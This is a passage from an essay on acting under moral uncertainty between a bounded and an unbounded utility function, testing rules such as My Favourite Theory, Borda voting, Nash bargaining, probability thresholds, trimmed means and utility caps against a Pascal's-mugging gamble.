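The gamble on 10^21 lives can serve as a test case. The agent has a credence of 0.999999 in B and one in a million in L, and can either save ten lives for certain or take a 10^−12 chance of creating 10^21. Saving the ten lives ranks higher under B, but under M the gamble is worth about 1000 and saving the ten lives about 9.95.

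### Following the likeliest candidate

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever candidate the agent finds most credible. Moral philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. An agent that follows it acts on B and saves the ten lives, however large the prize is.

People usually object that the rule ignores how much is at stake. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in B and 0.49 in L would still act entirely on B. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection assumes we can compare stakes across theories, and that the rule is appealing partly because it needs no such comparison. This reply is less convincing for B and L, since the value of the first life gives them a natural exchange rate.

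The rule also depends on how the agent counts its candidates. Suppose the agent is unsure where its limit lies, and divides its credence of 0.999999 equally among two million bounded functions with slightly different limits. Each has a credence of about one in two million, so L becomes the favourite and the agent takes the gamble. Gustafsson discusses a similar example from William MacAskill, and replies that anyone who thinks the similar versions belong together already has a way of counting theories, which the rule can use. But if the agent counts all bounded functions as one candidate, it needs another way to choose when they disagree.

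### Letting the candidates vote

In the 2008 comment thread, the participant who had been worrying about the bound suggested, as a stopgap, picking the few most credible utility functions and giving each an equal vote on what to do next, and called this a muddled compromise. With only B and L on the list, the vote is a tie. Adding the logarithm produces a two-to-one vote for the ten lives, because it also ranks them above the gamble. The outcome depends on which functions make the list, and a function that barely qualifies counts as much as one that is almost certainly correct.

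Weighting the votes by credence removes that problem. Under the Borda rule, which MacAskill adapted from voting theory, an option's score on each theory is the number of available options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds up the results. In the test case, the ten lives score 0.999998 and the gamble scores −0.999998.

However, a mugger can exploit this rule without changing the prize. Suppose he also offers a million other tickets, each with a 10^−13 chance of some number of lives between 10^15 and 10^21. B and L both rank all these tickets below the original gamble, so the agent has no reason to choose one. But L ranks them all above the ten lives, which puts the gamble 1,000,001 places above the ten lives on L, while on B it is still only one place below. Weighted by credence, the gamble's lead on L is slightly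 larger than its deficit on B, so the agent takes the gamble.

### Doing worse by every theory

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but now rejects it because of what it can do over a series of choices. He imagines someone with a credence of one half in each of two moral theories, who knows that a new argument is about to make one of them more credible. Say that their credence in that theory will rise to 0.6. The choice they then face depends on which theory the argument supports:

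| | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Argument supports the first theory: bold option | 5 | 1 |
| Argument supports the first theory: safe option | 4 | 4 |
| Argument supports the second theory: bold option | 1 | 5 |
| Argument supports the second theory: safe option | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value of always being bold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always playing safe is worth 4. The same holds if the second theory is true, so the person knows in advance that following the rule has a lower expected value than playing safe.

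This result doesn't depend on an exchange rate, because it compares the two policies only within each theory. It also applies to the Borda rule and to normalising by range or variance across the available options. When there are two options and two theories that disagree, all of these rules select the option that ranks higher under the more credible theory. Gustafsson gives a longer example in which the problem remains even though the argument doesn't affect which choice the person faces.

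The person could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to play safe and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and he sees no reason why an earlier plan should have special authority. Adding up values at a fixed exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, also avoids the loss. He concludes that this may still be our best approach to moral uncertainty, unless rationality requires being certain of one theory. That conclusion is unwelcome for an agent unsure between B and L, because at any fixed positive rate a large enough prize determines the choice.

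But the result gives the agent in the test case little reason to gamble. If B is correct, the chance that evidence will ever make L the likelier candidate is at most about one in a million. B's values span only 1000 units, so under B, following the likelier candidate lowers expected utility by at most about 0.001 units, while giving up the ten lives lowers it by 9.95.

### Bargaining

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a trader for each theory, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Each trader spends its share as its theory recommends, unless the traders find a deal they all prefer. An agent with a million dollars to give away would spend one dollar on the long shots that L favours and the rest as B recommends.

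Deals matter when separate spending would be wasteful. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If each theory's trader spends its half of the budget separately, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would rather buy bed nets to prevent malaria, so they agree to do that.

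If several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. For each deal, they multiply together the traders' gains compared with having no deal, then choose the deal with the largest product. Gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change which deal is chosen, so the traders don't need an exchange rate.

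When a choice can't be divided like money, as with the ten lives and the gamble, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each trader a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that trader's theory. The winner makes the choice. L's trader wants the gamble and B's trader wants the ten lives, so they have nothing to trade, and the agent would gamble with a probability of one in a million. One of the three authors finds it plausible to randomise in cases like this, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three also offer a second version, in which the agent does whatever the lottery is most likely to select, which here is saving the ten lives.

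A deal becomes possible if the mugger asks for little enough in exchange for his ticket. B's trader would lose 9.95 units if L's trader took control, so it would accept a loss of up to about 10^−5 units to remove the one-in-a-million chance of that happening. The two traders would therefore agree to accept a one-in-100,000 risk to one of the ten lives in exchange for the ticket. This seems a reasonable amount of influence for a function that is probably wrong, and a larger prize doesn't increase the loss that B's trader will accept.

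The main difficulty is deciding which choices the traders should bargain over together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two theories. The first slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. The second strongly opposes killing and slightly favors helping the homeless. If the traders bargain over each choice separately, she settles each by a coin toss. If they bargain over both together, each trader gives way on the choice that matters less to its theory, so she lets the two die and spends the money on reducing extinction risk.

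Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the traders bargain over every plan the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she gets the better result. This would also help in Gustafsson's example. Without a deal, each trader has an even chance of choosing the whole plan, and that chance is worth 3.7 to each. Both would prefer to play safe, which is worth 4. But they would have to make the deal before hearing the new argument and keep to it afterwards, so Gustafsson's objections to sticking to a plan would apply.

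### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could also keep adding up utilities but leave out anything too improbable. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that expected value is a sensible guide to a single bet because someone who accepts many such bets will end up with roughly the average. It therefore proposes that the agent ignore the probability of any event it would expect to happen less than once in a lifetime of such deals. An agent that took one deal every second for 60 years would take about 1.9 billion. With a 10^−12 chance of winning each one, it would expect about 0.002 wins, so it ignores the gamble and saves the ten lives.

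This reasoning doesn't extend to the agent's credence in L. L is correct either for all 1.9 billion deals or for none of them, so uncertainty about L doesn't average out over the deals. Suppose the gamble instead offers a one-in-10,000 chance of 10^12 lives. Over a lifetime of such deals, the agent would win about 190,000 times, so the threshold doesn't exclude the gamble. Its value under B is 0.1, far less than that of the ten lives. But its value under L is 10^8, which adds 100 to the mixture, so the agent takes the gamble. To refuse, it would have to ignore L, and nothing in the post's argument justifies that.

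One commenter on the post objected to the threshold itself. If a bad diet raises the risk of a million diseases by one in a million each, someone who considers the diseases one at a time will ignore them all, although together they make illness quite likely. Similarly, an agent might have a credence of one in ten that its utility function is unbounded, divided equally among a million possible functions. If it ignores every credence below one in a million, it ignores all million functions.

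The commenter who gave the diet example also pointed out that behaviour would change abruptly at the threshold. Someone with a lifespan of 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years but devote their life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. The post acknowledges that, under a threshold of one expected occurrence, most people also shouldn't wear seat belts. It suggests a lower threshold for people who are more averse to risk, but gives no principled way to set it.

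### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) suggest ignoring extreme valuations instead of improbable events. They assume the theories share a scale and borrow two statistical methods for keeping a few unusual measurements from distorting an average.

The first method is a trimmed mean. For each option, the agent lists the theories' valuations from lowest to highest. From each end, it removes as many theories as it can without removing more than a chosen share k of its total credence, then averages the rest. The second method is the median, the valuation with no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below. In the test case, setting k to 1 per cent removes L, leaving a value of 9.95 for the ten lives and 10^−9 for the gamble. The median gives the same values, and a larger prize doesn't change the result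 of either method.

To compare such rules, Szabo and colleagues give a formal definition of fanaticism. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that overturn the original ranking and impose their own. They prove that:

- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero, however small.
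- The trimmed mean is not fanatical up to the share it trims, but is fanatical at any level above that.
- The median is not fanatical at any level below one half.

The trimmed mean therefore also has a threshold. If the agent trims 1 per cent from each end, L has no influence at a credence of 1 per cent, but at 1.1 per cent L remains after the trimming and the gamble is worth about 11 million.

The median avoids this jump, but once any theory has more than half the credence, the median depends on that theory alone, however high the stakes are on the others. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise. The median also fails in Gustafsson's example, even though it uses a common scale. At a credence of 0.6, it follows the favoured theory each time, so the person again does worse in expectation on both theories.

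### Caution about the total

The agent could instead accept a common scale and be averse to risk about the total. On Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious agent gives small chances of good results less weight than their probabilities. It might square the probabilities, for example, so an even chance of 10 units is worth 2.5 instead of 5. In the test case, the chance that L is correct and the gamble succeeds is 10^−18. Squaring this gives 10^−36, so the prize of 10^21 lives adds only about 10^−15, and the agent saves the ten lives. But a prize of 10^38 lives would add 100, which outweighs the ten lives. As Baker points out, this kind of caution can't prevent fanaticism unless it reduces some probabilities to zero, and then it faces the objections to ignoring small probabilities.

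Baker tries out a limit of 100 on choiceworthiness, which works better. With that limit, L can add at most 10^−6 × 100 = 0.0001 to the gamble's score, however large the prize, while the ten lives score about 9.9. But the limit also makes large differences almost equal. Baker imagines someone with a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000 and 0.51 in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. Both differences shrink to almost exactly 100, so the person follows the second theory, although ten times as much is at stake on the first.

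### Doubt about the rule itself

An agent that considers all these rules will probably be unsure which is right. The 2025 blog post with Deals A, B and C argues that summing would still decide the agent's choice, because if there is some chance that tiny probabilities matter enormously and some chance that they don't matter at all, then on average they still matter enormously.

Suppose the agent gives a credence of one half to summing and one half to ignoring tiny probabilities. The gamble is worth 1000 under summing and 0 under the other rule, so its average value is 500, far more than the ten lives are worth. But averaging is itself a form of summing. If the agent instead handles its doubt by ignoring tiny probabilities, it ignores the 5 × 10^−19 chance that summing is right, L is correct and the gamble succeeds, so it saves the ten lives. Because each calculation assumes the rule it supports,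 neither can persuade someone who favours the other rule.

The blogger tries to avoid this by comparing deals. The first deal pays 500 billion units if value is unbounded and summing is right. The blogger judges it better than a second deal, which pays 50,000 units if value is bounded and ignoring tiny probabilities is right. A third deal offers a one-in-a-googolplex chance of infinite value, again only if value is unbounded and summing is right. Since the first and third deals pay only if summing is right, the blogger uses summing to choose between them and so prefers the third.

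An agent can resist by rejecting the last comparison, although the blogger says the only ways are to give up transitivity or to prefer the 50,000 units to the 500 billion. An agent that ignores tiny probabilities when handling its doubt will prefer the 500 billion units, because the infinite prize is far too unlikely. The drawback is that the agent rejects the infinite prize even though the rule that would be correct whenever either deal paid out ranks that prize higher.

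### Capping every candidate in advance

An agent's designer can settle the matter before the agent has to choose. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as allocating medical care. He argues that votes and parliaments of theories still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. Rules that add up scores on a common scale do have this problem, but the Nash solution gives the same result whatever units each theory uses.

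Eckersley prefers to leave such a system's objectives uncertain, for example by letting it treat two options as impossible to rank. A system that ranked options only when B and L agreed could not rank the ten lives against the gamble. It could then ask a person, choose at random, do nothing or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

A designer who wants the agent to decide for itself can cap every candidate utility function. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggested squeezing an unbounded function into a finite range while keeping its ranking of sure outcomes. Another commenter worried that an agent near its limit would rather cure a million people of cancer and receive a dollar than cure a million and one. The first commenter replied that the agent should add up the lives and dollars before squeezing the total. The extra cure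 then still counts for more than the dollar, and only choices between gambles change.

Suppose the designer replaces L with a function of the same shape as B but with a limit of 10^12. At a credence of one in a million, the new function adds at most a million units to the mixture, so the mixture never exceeds about 1,001,000. A 10^−12 chance of any number of lives is then worth at most about a millionth of a unit, and the agent saves the ten lives whatever the mugger promises. The designer could choose a higher limit, but above about 10^19, the agent would again give up the ten lives for a 10^−12 chance of a large enough prize.

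The cap has the same effect as moving all of the agent's credence in L to a different function, but it doesn't give the agent any new evidence about L. An agent that can reconsider its values might ask whether the designer was right to do this, and its doubt about the bound would return.

If L is the correct function, the cap makes the agent give up a lot of expected value. In the test case, the agent saves ten lives instead of taking a gamble worth a billion in expectation. It would also be as timid with a very large population as B is with 10,000 lives. With 10^13 happy lives secure, it would refuse to exchange them for a 99.995 per cent chance of 10^20, which under L is worth almost ten million times as much.
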